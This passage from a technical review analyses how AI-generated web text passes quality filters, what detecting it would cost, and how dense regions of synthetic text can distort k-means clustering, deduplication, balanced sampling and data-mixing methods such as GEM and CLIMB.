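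This doesn't prove that the DCLM classifier gives web pages higher scores for being AI-generated. Instruction data is mostly questions and answers, so the classifier may have learned to give that format higher scores, whoever wrote the text. A fair test would compare its scores for human-written and AI-generated pages on the same subjects and in the same format.

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, rate the educational value of 460,000 web pages from an early 2024 crawl on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a much smaller model on most of those ratings, used it to score all of FineWeb, and kept pages with a rounded score of at least 3. This classifier learned a language model's judgement of good educational writing, but its training examples were real web pages rather than a set of model-written text.

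Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how such classifiers score prose written by a language model. They had Alibaba's language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information unchanged, then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. The rewritten pages scored higher on average with all three classifiers, by 0.30 points with FineWeb-Edu's (1.49 versus 1.19) and by 0.43 and 0.41 points with Nvidia's.

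Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of pages scored 2 or lower in the original but passed the threshold of 3 after rewriting. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose in all 26 subject areas. Since the rewritten pages count as AI-generated text, this is the most direct evidence that filters can favour such text over human writing with the same content. However, the experiment changed both the style and the author, so a human editor imitating Wikipedia might have raised the scores as much. The result also may not apply to AI-generated shop text, which rarely imitates Wikipedia.

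The ratings used for training seem to be part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 documents by the same criteria as the language model, and the students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. However, the experimenters chose the documents from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the sample was not typical.

A strict filter can raise the share of AI-generated text even if it favors such text only modestly. FineWeb-Edu's threshold removes 92% of FineWeb. Suppose the filter keeps 8% of human-written pages and, because of their style, 14% of AI-generated ones. If 10% of pages are AI-generated before filtering, about 16% are afterwards.

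Subject preferences could have the opposite effect. FineWeb-Edu keeps more pages about education and history and fewer about business, travel and real estate. AI-generated text is much more common on commercial sites than on university sites, so a filter that removes sales pages may also remove a lot of it. Together, style and subject preferences could increase or decrease the share of AI-generated text.

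A classifier's effect also depends on its threshold. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed text, applied a version of the DCLM classifier at an extremely low threshold to remove only noisy pages. At such a low threshold, the classifier has much less influence on which readable pages remain.

### Measurements on filtered text

No published study appears to have run one detector on the same recent crawl before and after filtering, which would be the most direct measurement. He and Govindan's survey is a partial substitute. Before scoring any page, they applied rules from Dolma, an open training corpus, and excluded pages that mostly repeated others on the same site. They still classified 7.3% of all sites in their Common Crawl sample as mostly AI-generated, and 20.9% of those from the first seven months of 2026.

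The 7.3% is a share of sites, but it allows a rough comparison with *GEM*. In a separate sample of sites that had switched to AI, 65% of the later pages scored below 0.902 on Binoculars. If the same were true of the 7.3%, flagged pages from those sites alone would make up nearly 5% of all the pages sampled. That is about ten times the *GEM* figure, with the same detector and broadly similar quality rules.

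The filters are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference. He and Govindan's sample covered 2020 to July 2026, and *GEM*'s may be much older. He and Govindan also weighted small and large sites equally, while the *GEM* team removed duplicates across sites and may have used a stricter threshold.

In He and Govindan's counts, the Dolma rules kept 85% of pages with enough English text in the recent sample and 79% in a sample from 2014. The rules did not reject recent pages more often, though this may be because recent pages are better formatted. One car-maintenance site in the survey began each of its later guides with a formatting marker that a chatbot had left behind.

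Hugging Face's *FineWeb* reports that models trained on the last few crawls performed unusually well, possibly in part because of AI-generated text. The developers knew of no foolproof detector, so as a proxy they counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "it's important to note". Their combined frequency stayed roughly constant until the crawl of early 2023 and then rose steeply.

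These counts show a trend, but they can't be used to calculate what share of the text is AI-generated. People also write "delve", most chatbot texts contain none of the seven phrases, and newer models may use them less often. Hugging Face acknowledges the first two problems. Its team expected the amount of AI-generated text in new crawls to keep growing.

### What screening would cost

Some published pipelines have no step that tests for AI authorship. *AICC* (2025), which compares two methods of extracting text from web pages, lists five steps after extraction: exact deduplication, language identification, rules on text quality, blocklists, and near-duplicate removal.

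Expense is one possible reason. Binoculars runs two models, each with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models that developers already run over entire corpora are much smaller. The classifier that scored FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens for educational value has about 110 million parameters, and the scoring still took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors.

At the prices He and Govindan quote, scoring the 9.7 billion documents left in the *Olmo 3* pool after deduplication would cost about $2 million with Binoculars. Pangram's commercial detector would cost roughly $650 million, before any bulk discount.

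Measuring the share of AI-generated text in a corpus costs much less than removing that text. Scoring a random sample of 10,000 documents would cost about $2 with Binoculars and around $670 with Pangram. Corpus builders could therefore publish a reasonably informative estimate for each new crawl, even if they can't afford to screen every document.

For full screening, Myakala and colleagues' SynthSentry tool runs three small models over each document. On a single processor core, without the usual optimisations, this took between 3,674 and 7,047 hours per billion tokens. Running the models only on batches that a quicker check of word statistics had placed near the threshold cut the time by about 62%. Myakala and colleagues also suggest saving time by reusing the scores from a pipeline's existing perplexity filter.

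Deleting the documents that a detector flags also removes human writing, and the benefit may be small. Suppose 5% of the documents left after filtering are AI-generated and a curator deletes everything that Binoculars flags. With a sensitivity of 34% and a false-positive rate of 3%, most of the deleted documents are human-written, and the AI-generated share falls only to 3.5%.

Deleting flagged pages could remove scripture, legal notices and other widely copied human-written text more often than ordinary prose. The human-written sites that He and Govindan's method mislabelled as AI-generated included one that hosts the Bible, which language models have largely memorised, and an HP shopping site whose pages still contained standard disclaimers after text extraction.

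Removing whole sites would spare more human writing. The method from He and Govindan rarely flagged human-written sites, even those where a chatbot had polished the drafts. But removing whole sites would leave AI-generated pages on mostly human-written sites, and the method misses sites written by many of the newest models.

A small experiment by Myakala and colleagues shows the risk of removing too much. They mixed documents containing eight invented facts into a collection in which 70% of the text was synthetic. They then deleted the most suspicious documents in stages and trained a small model on the rest. The model's recall did not fall until they had deleted 75% of the collection. By then they had removed two of the eight fact documents in one version of the experiment, where recall fell from 100% to 75%, and three in the other, where it fell from 87.5% to 62.5%. The collection had only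 37 parts, so the percentages are weak evidence about real corpora.

### Using older crawls

Developers can avoid most AI-generated text without a detector by using only crawls from before ChatGPT. DCLM's pool, for example, contains only crawls from before 2023. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) used this pool and notes that it probably contains little AI-generated text, but predicts that the share will rise in newer crawls.

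That paper also projects that, with enough computing power, models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl data will outperform those trained on the filtered versions it tested. This would take a very large amount, up to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. If developers with that much computing power relaxed their filters, more AI-generated text would reach their models. The experiments can't show whether that text would be harmless, because the crawls they used contain so little of it.

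Other corpora end on a particular date only because that is when their builders finished. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an openly released language model, describes training data in five languages from FineWeb-2, whose 96 crawls run from 2013 to April 2024. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 7.0% of .com pages and 2.1% of .edu pages already contained AI-generated text in February and March 2024. A model released in 2026 can therefore train on far less AI-generated text than the current web contains, even if nobody screened for it.

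According to *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the English FineWeb corpus now includes crawls up to June 2025. If the share of eligible pages containing AI-generated text rose steadily during 2025, it was about 14% before filtering in the latest of those crawls.

A cut-off in 2022 also excludes everything people have written since, including descriptions of later events, laws and software. Graphite estimates that half of new articles are AI-generated, which would mean people still write the other half. Developers who want that half have to either accept some AI-generated text or use a detector that will also delete some human writing.

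## How dense regions of similar text affect clustering

AI-generated text that survives filtering can change which human-written pages developers delete, sample or repeat when they curate a training corpus. Developers base these choices on clusters of similar documents, and a large number of similar AI-generated pages can alter those clusters.

### Why developers cluster documents

Developers can use clustering to find pages that repeat the same content in different words. Comparing every pair among a million documents takes about 500 billion comparisons. If a developer first divides the documents into 1,000 equal groups and compares only within groups, the number drops to about 500 million. This saving depends on the groups having similar sizes. A single group containing half of the documents would need about 125 billion comparisons.

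Clustering also helps developers balance subjects. Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that training data should be large, diverse and balanced, but that a few common subjects dominate most web collections. To test whether balance matters, they made some classes in a well-known image collection far more common than others. Accuracy fell from 82.7% with the original collection to 57.0% with the most uneven version.

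The third use is data mixing. Common Crawl has no subject labels, so developers who want to give medicine more weight than celebrity news first need to group its pages roughly by subject.

### How k-means forms groups

The usual algorithm is k-means. It looks for groups that make the total squared distance between documents and their group averages as small as possible:

J = Σⱼ Σ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

The inner sum covers every document in group j. Here x is a document's embedding, μⱼ is the average embedding of the group, and ‖x − μⱼ‖ is the distance between them. The developer chooses the number of groups and a set of starting averages, and the algorithm then repeats two steps:

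1. Assign each document to the group with the nearest average.
2. Recalculate each group's average from the documents now in it.

The algorithm stops when no document changes groups. Neither step can increase J, but the final groups may still be far from the best possible ones. *Impact of Strategic Sampling and Supervision Policies on Semi-supervised Learning* (2022) notes that the starting averages can determine the outcome.

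Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but an example with one number per page shows how new pages move the boundaries between groups. Three neighbouring groups have averages of −1, 0 and 2, and the middle group holds 100 human-written pages. The boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring averages, at −0.5 and 1. 300 AI-generated pages are then added at 1, exactly on the upper boundary, and the algorithm happens to assign them to the middle group. That group's average becomes (100 × 0 + 300 × 1) / 400 = 0.75, which moves the boundaries to −0.125 and 1.375.

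| | Left boundary | Middle average | Right boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI-generated pages | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | −0.125 | 0.75 | 1.375 |

Human-written pages between −0.5 and −0.125 now move to the left group, and those between 1 and 1.375 move from the right group to the middle one, even though their text has not changed.

The averages of the left and right groups then shift to the right, because the left group has gained pages and the right group has lost its leftmost ones. The boundaries move again, and the middle average drifts further towards the AI-generated pages.

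### Larger groups or more groups

The algorithm can end in two quite different results. Suppose that 100 human-written pages lie at each of −1, 0 and 2, and the 300 AI-generated pages lie at 1. From the starting averages above, the algorithm stops after one update, with the human-written pages at 0 in the same group as the AI-generated pages and J equal to 75.

A better solution puts the human pages at −1 and 0 in one group and the AI-generated pages in a group of their own, which lowers J to 50. The algorithm could reach this solution from different starting averages. It separates the AI-generated text from human text, but it also combines two human subjects that previously had separate groups.

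The general rule is that merging two groups of n₁ and n₂ documents, whose averages are a distance d apart, adds this amount to J:

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × d²

In the example, to minimize its objective, the clustering algorithm would put fewer than 100 AI-generated pages in a group with human-written pages, but would give more than 100 their own group.

The same rule explains why k-means tends to form groups of similar size. Merging two subjects of 1,000 pages each, at a distance of 1, adds 500 to J. Merging a subject of 10 pages with one of 1,000 pages adds only 485, even if they are seven times as far apart. K-means therefore tends to split large subjects and merge rare ones with unrelated text. This makes one giant AI-generated group less likely, but a rare subject written about by humans can still end up grouped with unrelated pages.

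The tendency toward balanced groups also doesn't always hold. *Too Much Information Kills Information* (2020) points out that many clustering algorithms that otherwise perform well fail to produce balanced groups, and proposes one that enforces group sizes.

A classical result is that, when the number of groups is very large, the best arrangement has a density of averages proportional to p^(d/(d+2)) at each point, where p is the density of documents there and d is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, a region with eight times the density of documents gets 5.7 times the density of averages, and each of its groups holds about 1.4 times as many documents.

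A region can be dense because it holds many pages or because its pages lie close together, and the two affect k-means differently. Doubling the number of pages in a ten-dimensional region raises its number of groups by about 78%. Squeezing the same pages into half the width cuts the number of groups to about a third, so each group holds about three times as many pages. K-means should therefore give AI-generated text more groups if it is plentiful, but fewer and larger ones if it is unusually uniform.

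The effect of a dense region therefore depends heavily on the number of groups. With only a few dozen groups, the region may contain one average or none, and whether it shares a group with human text depends largely on the starting averages. With thousands, the region should have many groups to itself, and the main drawback is that fewer remain to separate the topics of human text.

### Embeddings in a narrow cone

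*GEM* predicts the worse outcome, cluster collapse, in which a few very large clusters absorb documents that belong in separate ones. Its argument is based partly on anisotropy, the tendency of some models' embeddings to crowd into a narrow cone of directions. Even unrelated documents then have a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles.

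A narrow cone of embeddings cannot cause collapse by itself. K-means depends only on the differences between embeddings, so adding the same numbers to every embedding, or shrinking them all by the same factor, leaves the groups unchanged. The argument holds only if documents are spread unevenly within the cone, and *GEM* describes the crowded regions as non-uniform.

The paper also argues that straight-line distance is a poor fit for modern embeddings because developers train embedding models for cosine similarity. But if every embedding has length 1, the two measures rank pairs of documents identically, because the squared distance between two documents is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

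Clustering by Euclidean distance can give different groups than clustering by cosine similarity because group averages differ in length. The average of many similar unit-length embeddings has a length close to 1, while the average of a varied group is much shorter. Suppose a tight group's average has length 0.9, a loose group's has length 0.5, and a page has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to each. The page's squared distance is 1.27 to the tight average and 0.95 to the loose one, so it joins the loose group. Plain k-means may therefore build a large, loose group of leftover pages, a form of collapse in which outlying pages end up outside the dense group.

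Spherical k-means removes this effect by rescaling every average to length 1. In *GEM*'s tests, the change raised the trained model's average benchmark score from 39.94 to 42.77 with the mixing algorithm DoReMi but lowered it slightly, from 40.72 to 40.63, with another, RegMix. These results don't show that the change helps in general, and they come from ordinary web data rather than a test of AI-generated text.

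### Whether AI-generated text is denser

*GEM* reports no direct measurement of how dense synthetic regions are. The best available evidence is the survey by Dolezal and colleagues. The average similarity between pages made with AI was 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 between human-written pages. Across the survey's monthly samples, the average similarity of all pages also rose with the estimated amount of AI text (correlation 0.47).

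The 33% difference in average similarity corresponds to a difference of only about 2% in how spread out the pages are. For embeddings of length 1, the average squared distance from the overall average is 1 minus the average similarity, which is 0.930 for the pages made with AI and 0.947 for the human-written ones. Similarities this close to zero also show that the small embedding model used here, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, does not place web pages in a narrow cone.

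Some of the difference may come from subject matter. If people use chatbots more for product pages than for personal essays, AI-generated pages will be more alike even if chatbots' writing on each subject is as varied as people's. Other changes on the web over those years could also contribute to the monthly correlation. Dolezal and colleagues also measured style by comparing the short character sequences in pages, and found no statistically significant link with the amount of AI text.

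An average over random pairs is also a poor way to find small dense regions. Suppose 10,000 AI-generated pages form 1,000 clumps of ten nearly identical pages, with no similarity between clumps. Two random pages would share a clump less than 0.1% of the time, so the clumps would add less than 0.001 to the average similarity. The survey could have missed thousands of such clumps. A better test would measure how close each page is to its nearest neighbours and compare the results for AI-generated and human-written pages on the same subject.

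The evidence for dense regions of template text is much stronger. Li and colleagues found clusters of web pages in which up to 99.96% of the documents were duplicates in meaning. A chatbot that fills in the same outline for 500 towns could produce such a region, but so could a simple program that inserts town names into a template.

How dense a region looks also depends on the embedding model. In *D4*, a study of data selection, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) took each document's embedding from the last token that a small language model read, which favoured similarities in how documents end. They warn that thousands of unrelated Wikipedia articles might form one group if someone added the same e-mail to the end of each. Stock chatbot conclusions might have a similar effect, but the study did not test this.

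They also tried embedding models that read only the beginning of a document. These models seemed to group long documents together regardless of content. With such a model, formulaic introductions could affect clustering more than formulaic endings.

### Deleting pages that say the same thing

SemDeDup, a method for removing semantic duplicates, can thin out a dense region directly. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) tested it on text by dividing documents from the C4 corpus into 11,000 groups with k-means. They treated any two documents in the same group as duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. They kept the document least similar to the group average from each set of duplicates and deleted the others. NVIDIA now includes the method in its data curation software.

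At a strict threshold, SemDeDup found template pages that differed only in a place or a name. A looser threshold also removed many differently worded advertisements for Nike shoes. Models trained on the 80% of C4 that SemDeDup kept performed as well as models trained on the 96% kept by a method that compares wording. C4 predates ChatGPT, so chatbots did not produce these dense regions.

Applied to a recent crawl, SemDeDup would delete close paraphrases of an AI-generated article and keep articles that cover the same points but are less similar to it. The similarity threshold determines how much of a dense region of AI-generated text it removes. SemDeDup can also miss duplicates if the region is split between groups, because it only compares documents within the same group.

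The rule for choosing which document to keep might even favour human writing. If a set of duplicates contains one human-written article and nine chatbot paraphrases of it, the group average will probably be closer to the paraphrases. The human article may then be the least similar to that average, and so be the one kept. This is a conjecture, and in image tests by Abbas and colleagues, which duplicate was kept made almost no difference to the trained model.

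Tirumala and colleagues found that dense regions also affect methods that use clusters for other purposes. After removing pages with nearly identical wording from a large sample of Common Crawl, they still found very tight groups of template pages, including one of notices about suspended Californian companies and another of pages about US topographic maps. They concluded that such regions cause k-means to "waste valuable cluster assignments on duplicated text", which leaves fewer clusters for other subjects.

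D4 first runs SemDeDup and keeps 75% of the documents. It then runs k-means again, so that the deleted duplicates no longer influence the cluster averages. Finally, it discards the documents closest to each new average, because these are the most typical and a model probably learns the least from them.

Running k-means a second time, after removing duplicates, largely eliminated the unusually tight groups, and skipping this step made the results significantly worse. A model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on documents selected by D4 reached the same prediction error in about 20% fewer steps than one trained on randomly chosen documents. This is good evidence that dense regions can impair clustering in ways that affect the trained model, and that removing duplicates before clustering helps.

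D4's last step would also remove AI-generated text if that text sat close to its group's average. In the one-dimensional example, the AI-generated pages lie 0.25 from the average of 0.75, and the human-written pages lie 0.75 from it. Discarding the closest half of the group would delete 200 AI-generated pages and no human-written ones, reducing the AI-generated share from 75% to 50%.

Pruning with D4 made models worse at predicting ordinary web text, even as they improved on other text and on benchmarks. Tirumala and colleagues found that the most affected web test documents were close to training documents, in the regions that D4 thins out.

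### Sampling evenly across groups

Deleting duplicates doesn't balance the subjects in a dataset. *IronViT* (2026), which describes a training method for image models, makes this point and adds a separate balancing stage based on the hierarchical k-means of Vo and colleagues.

Hierarchical k-means starts by dividing documents into many small groups. It then applies k-means to the averages of those groups, counting each average once however many documents it represents. Repeating this produces a tree with a few broad groups at the top. The developer divides the sampling budget evenly among the broad groups, then among the smaller groups within each, and so on down to individual documents.

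Each level of clustering reduces the influence of dense regions. In one dimension, the formula for the density of averages implies that a region 1,000 times as dense as its surroundings has 10 times their density of averages after the first level and about twice their density after the second. In ten dimensions, the figures are 316 and 121 times, so the influence of dense regions falls much more slowly.

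Resampling can speed this up. At each level, the algorithm takes a limited number of points near each average and recalculates the averages from those points alone, which stops crowded groups from dominating. *MarineSet* (2026) clustered underwater sound recordings using four levels, with 6,000, 400, 40 and 10 groups, and ten rounds of resampling.

When applied to text, Vo and colleagues' balancing method improved the trained model's scores on all four reported benchmarks. On a set of hard science questions, for example, the score rose from 35.5 to 40.1. The experiment did not separate AI-generated from human-written text, so the improvement shows only that balancing can help.

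The effect of equal sampling on AI-generated text depends on how widely that text is spread. If it fills one of ten broad groups and makes up 30% of the corpus, sampling equally from each group reduces its share to 10%. But if AI-generated pages are spread across every subject, as the small difference in average similarity suggests, balancing subjects leaves their share roughly unchanged.

Sampling equally from each group can also increase the share of AI-generated text. Suppose a corpus of a million documents is divided into ten broad groups, and one group consists of 5,000 AI-generated documents, or 0.5% of the corpus. A developer who wants a sample of 100,000 documents would try to take 10,000 from each group. The AI-generated group has only 5,000, so all of them would enter the sample and make up about 5% of it.

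In *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, Chen (2025) observed this kind of shortage in medical images. Two dense regions contained about two-thirds of the collection, and samples larger than 1% of the data remained significantly uneven because the smallest groups ran out of images. Hierarchical sampling can therefore leave an abundant kind of text overrepresented even when the tree is well balanced.

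The rule for picking documents within a group also matters. *MarineSet* selects the recordings closest to each average, which is the opposite of D4's rule. In the one-dimensional example, picking the 100 pages closest to the middle group's average would yield only AI-generated pages, while picking 100 at random would yield about 75 AI-generated pages and 25 human ones.

Some developers instead limit group sizes while k-means is running. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling* (2024) divides text into 64 groups at each level of a tree. If a group exceeds 2.2% of the documents, about 1.4 times an equal share, the algorithm randomly splits its documents between that group and the smallest one. This prevents giant groups, but it pulls the smallest group's average towards the dense region. If the smallest group represented a rare topic in human writing, that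 topic may no longer have its own group.

### From groups to mixing weights

Data mixing can treat a dense region of similar text as a separate subject. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated method that uses k-means to divide web text into 1,000 groups. Small classifiers trained on a language model's ratings then score the groups for quality, educational value, information and advertising. In the main experiment, this step removed 760 groups, and the method merged those of the remaining 240 whose averages were close together, leaving a few broad groups. The paper gives the final number as 16 in one place and 21 in another.

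The method then searches for the best weights by training small models on different mixtures, fitting a predictor to their benchmark scores, and using the predictor to choose more promising mixtures. It tested 112 mixtures over three rounds. A model with about a billion parameters averaged 60.41 on the benchmarks when trained on the resulting mixture, compared with 57.93 when trained on randomly selected data.

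None of these steps is designed to remove AI-generated text. The quality check would probably remove a dense region of thin advertising copy, along with any human-written pages in the same groups. A region of polished explanations could pass the check and then form a broad group if its average lay far enough from the others. The search would assign that group a weight like any other subject.

That weight could be high. In the main search, most groups received almost no weight, while one received 18% of the mixture. If an AI-generated group held 2% of the corpus and received a weight of 18%, its share would rise ninefold. Such a group might raise benchmark scores, since Niklaus and colleagues found that text rewritten by a language model can do so. The developer would then believe the search had chosen the group for its subject, when its style or source was part of the reason.

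Mixed groups cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a corpus has 300 human-written pages on each of health, travel and software, plus 100 AI-generated pages spread evenly across the three subjects. K-means might group the pages exactly by subject, or it might put all of the AI-generated pages in the health group. In either case, a mixing algorithm then raises the health group's weight by half and reduces the other two in proportion.

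| Part of the mixture | Original share | After reweighting, groups follow subject | After reweighting, AI-generated pages in health group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, health | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Human-written, travel | 30% | 22.5% | 20% |
| Human-written, software | 30% | 22.5% | 20% |
| AI-generated, all subjects | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Changing a subject's weight doesn't affect the AI-generated share when the subject groups are accurate. With the distorted groups, the same change raises that share by half and removes more human writing about travel and software. The algorithm measures only the combined effect, so if the AI-generated pages hurt the benchmark scores, it may reduce the weight of human health pages too.

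K-means could plausibly group documents with different content because they share chatbot phrasing. In one case that *GEM* describes, it made a similar mistake, grouping a technical abstract on endoscopic surgery with a news article about sunscreen, apparently because both used general medical vocabulary.

Whether AI-generated text gets too much or too little weight depends on the mixing algorithm. DoReMi gives more weight to groups of text that a small model predicts much worse than a reference model does. AI-generated text is usually easy to predict, so both models may do well on it and DoReMi may give it little weight. RegMix and CLIMB choose weights using the results of many trial mixtures, so they would give AI-generated text more weight if it improved the chosen score.

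Distorted groups may also matter less than this suggests. Diao and colleagues varied the initial number of groups from 48 to 2,000 and the final number from 15 to 30. The average score ranged only from 59.90 to 60.59, a difference much smaller than the gain over random selection. Their search apparently works about as well with quite different ways of dividing the same text. However, they did not test groups distorted by a dense AI region, and systematically mixing subject and origin could do more harm than changing the number of groups.

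Developers can avoid the clustering problem by using fixed categories. WebOrganizer, which *GEM* uses as a comparison, uses classifiers to label each page by topic or format. The categories are set in advance, so a million new kettle guides cannot move a boundary or create a category. They would still enlarge the household category, and a developer who samples in proportion to category size would train on more kettle guides.

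Fixed categories have weaknesses too. A category for tutorials or lists may contain far more AI-generated text than one for personal stories, in which case format weights would again partly determine how much AI-generated text is in the training mix. *GEM* also argues that categories designed by people may not match the distinctions that matter to a model. In its tests, WebOrganizer's topics had a slightly lower average score than plain k-means with RegMix (40.08 versus 40.72) but a higher one with the other two mixing algorithms.

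Whichever method they use, developers can check whether their groups reflect the origin of the text as well as its subject before setting weights. Running a detector on 200 documents from each of 24 groups would take 4,800 checks and cost about $320 with Pangram's commercial detector, at the prices He and Govindan quote. If the detector flagged 60% of one group and 5% of each of the others, the weight of that group would largely determine how much AI-generated text is in the training data.

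## Stress tests that mix synthetic text into web data

Nobody can label every AI-generated page in a real crawl, so researchers can test how such text affects clustering by adding a known amount of it to human writing and comparing the groups before and after. *GEM* mixed the synthetic corpus Cosmopedia into web data and found that k-means put 37.5% of the synthetic text into two very large groups. The paper's own method, also called GEM, kept its groups balanced.

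The paper describes the test in one sentence of an appendix, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing what Cosmopedia contains and how GEM works.

### What Cosmopedia contains

According to its code documentation, Hugging Face's *Cosmopedia* (2024) contains more than 30 million files, with 25 billion tokens in total, that imitate textbooks, blog posts, stories and WikiHow articles. A single language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, wrote all of them, using more than 10,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 processors.

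Cosmopedia's topics come largely from the web. Hugging Face's team clustered samples of web pages by topic and prompted the model to write new text on those topics, trying to cover the knowledge in web corpora such as RefinedWeb. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which used seven parts of Cosmopedia as test data, reports that other parts started from scientific texts or existing synthetic conversations.

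A hypothetical web page about limescale could lead to a textbook chapter on hard water for schoolchildren and a blog post on the same subject for adults. Hugging Face says it varied the source material, format and intended audience to cover many topics with few duplicates. The team also ran MinHash deduplication on the results. According to Analytics India Magazine, the published corpus includes the prompt, source, format and audience of its texts, so researchers can select parts that match a given set of web pages.

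Cosmopedia could be more or less dense than the AI-generated text in a real crawl. Its planned variety should make it less dense than a website that publishes the same chatbot article under 500 town names. But relying on one model makes it denser. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, gave identical prompts to several models and found that two texts from the same model were more alike than two from different models.

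If the average similarity is 0.30 for two texts from one model and 0.20 for two texts from different models, a collection drawn equally from five models has an average similarity of 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.22. A corpus from one model, with its average of 0.30, would overstate how uniform such a collection is. Tripto and colleagues mostly studied short comments on YouTube videos, so the difference may be larger or smaller for web pages.

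The subject matter differs too. Cosmopedia consists mainly of explanations and stories, while AI-generated web text is most common on commercial sites.

### How GEM forms groups

GEM first scales every embedding to length 1, which places all documents on the surface of a sphere. Only the direction of an embedding then matters. The method describes each group with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on that surface. The density of group k at document i is:

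fᵢₖ = C(κₖ) × exp(κₖ μₖ·xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the document's embedding and μₖ is the group's mean direction, so μₖ·xᵢ is their cosine similarity. The concentration κₖ is high when the group's documents lie close to its mean direction. C(κₖ) is the constant that makes the density add up to 1 over the sphere.

The concentration matters for dense regions, and k-means has no counterpart to it. Suppose embeddings have 768 numbers, a common size, and two groups have concentrations of 900 and 1,300. A page with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to both mean directions fits the looser group (900) better, while a page with a similarity of 0.8 to both fits the tighter group (1,300) better. A dense region of AI-generated text can therefore form a tight group without attracting human-written pages that lie further out.

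GEM looks for the groups and assignments that make this objective as large as possible:

F = Σᵢ Σₖ γᵢₖ log(αₖ fᵢₖ) + Σᵢ H(γᵢ) − (λ/2) Σₖ (πₖ − 1/K)²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, k | A document and a group |
| N, K | The number of documents and the number of groups |
| γᵢₖ | The fraction of document i assigned to group k; a document's fractions add up to 1 |
| αₖ | The prior weight of group k, fixed at 1/K |
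| fᵢₖ | The density of group k at document i |
| H(γᵢ) | The entropy of document i's assignment, −Σₖ γᵢₖ log γᵢₖ |
| πₖ | The share of all documents in group k, (1/N) Σᵢ γᵢₖ |
| λ | The strength of the penalty on unequal group sizes |

The first term rewards assigning documents to groups that fit them. The entropy term favours splitting a document among several groups when they fit it about equally well, and the last term penalises unequal group sizes.

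In practice, most documents go almost entirely to one group. With the concentrations of about 900 that *GEM* reports, and ignoring the penalty, a document with a cosine similarity of 0.60 to one group and 0.59 to another is assigned more than 99.9% to the first. The split becomes more even only when the difference shrinks to about 0.001, where it is roughly 71% to 29%.

In ordinary mixture models, a group that gains documents also gains prior weight, which leads it to gain still more documents. Fixing the priors removes this feedback loop. K-means has no such weights, so fixed priors do not explain why GEM might do better than k-means.

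The algorithm starts from groups found by spherical k-means and repeats two steps:

1. Hold the groups fixed and adjust the assignments to increase F.
2. Hold the assignments fixed and recalculate each group's mean direction and concentration.

The new mean direction is the weighted average of the group's embeddings, rescaled to length 1. Before rescaling, the average has a length Rₖ, which is close to 1 for a tight group. In d dimensions, the new concentration is approximately:

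κₖ ≈ (Rₖd − Rₖ³) / (1 − Rₖ²)

The paper proves that the objective, F, never decreases from one round to the next if each step works as intended. F therefore converges, but this doesn't guarantee that the groups are useful.

Running these steps on trillions of tokens would take too much compute, so the team ran them on a sample of about 3 billion tokens. They then used the resulting groups to train a fastText classifier, a small, fast model that predicts a document's group directly from its words, and sorted the rest of the corpus with it.

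The classifier matched GEM's groups for 75.13% of test documents, compared with 72.92% for a similar classifier trained on k-means groups. About a quarter of documents may therefore end up in a different group from the one GEM would assign. The classifier also has no penalty for unequal group sizes, so groups balanced in the sample can become unbalanced in the full corpus. Because it relies on wording, it might also sort some AI-generated pages by chatbot phrases instead of subject, though the team did not test this.

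### The size penalty as printed

As printed, the formula gives the penalty almost no influence. The group share πₖ is an average over all N documents, so moving one document changes it by only 1/N. The first term, by contrast, counts every document in full. Moving a document from group a to group b reduces the penalty by approximately:

(λ/N) × (πₐ − π_b)

Suppose the sample contains 3 million documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, with 25% in one group and 4% in another. With the paper's λ of 5,000, moving a document from the large group to the small one improves the objective by 5,000 × 0.21 / 3,000,000 = 0.00035. If the document's cosine similarity to the small group is 0.01 lower, the move also worsens the objective by 900 × 0.01 = 9. The penalty would need to be about 26,000 times stronger to offset that loss.

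Even if every document were in one group, the penalty for the whole corpus would be only about 2,400. 270 documents with a similarity difference of 0.01 would outweigh it.

The pseudocode doesn't resolve the problem. It divides by N to calculate each group's share, then increases a stand-in for the objective. Because the penalty is quadratic, this stand-in exactly equals F for fixed groups, so the penalty is just as weak. No step multiplies the penalty by N or averages the first two terms over documents.

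Either change would raise the penalty's contribution in the same example from 0.00035 to 1,050, enough to outweigh any realistic difference in similarity. A gap of one percentage point between two groups would contribute 50, which offsets a similarity difference of about 0.056, so the groups would have to be nearly equal in size.

*GEM* probably used a rescaled version. The paper says λ was chosen to match the scale of the concentrations, which makes sense only if both numbers act on individual documents. But the paper doesn't state the rescaling, so another researcher who followed the printed algorithm could get quite different groups.

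### The Cosmopedia result

If the test used 24 groups, as the main experiments did, an even spread would put 8.3% of Cosmopedia in any two groups. K-means put 4.5 times that share in its two largest groups.

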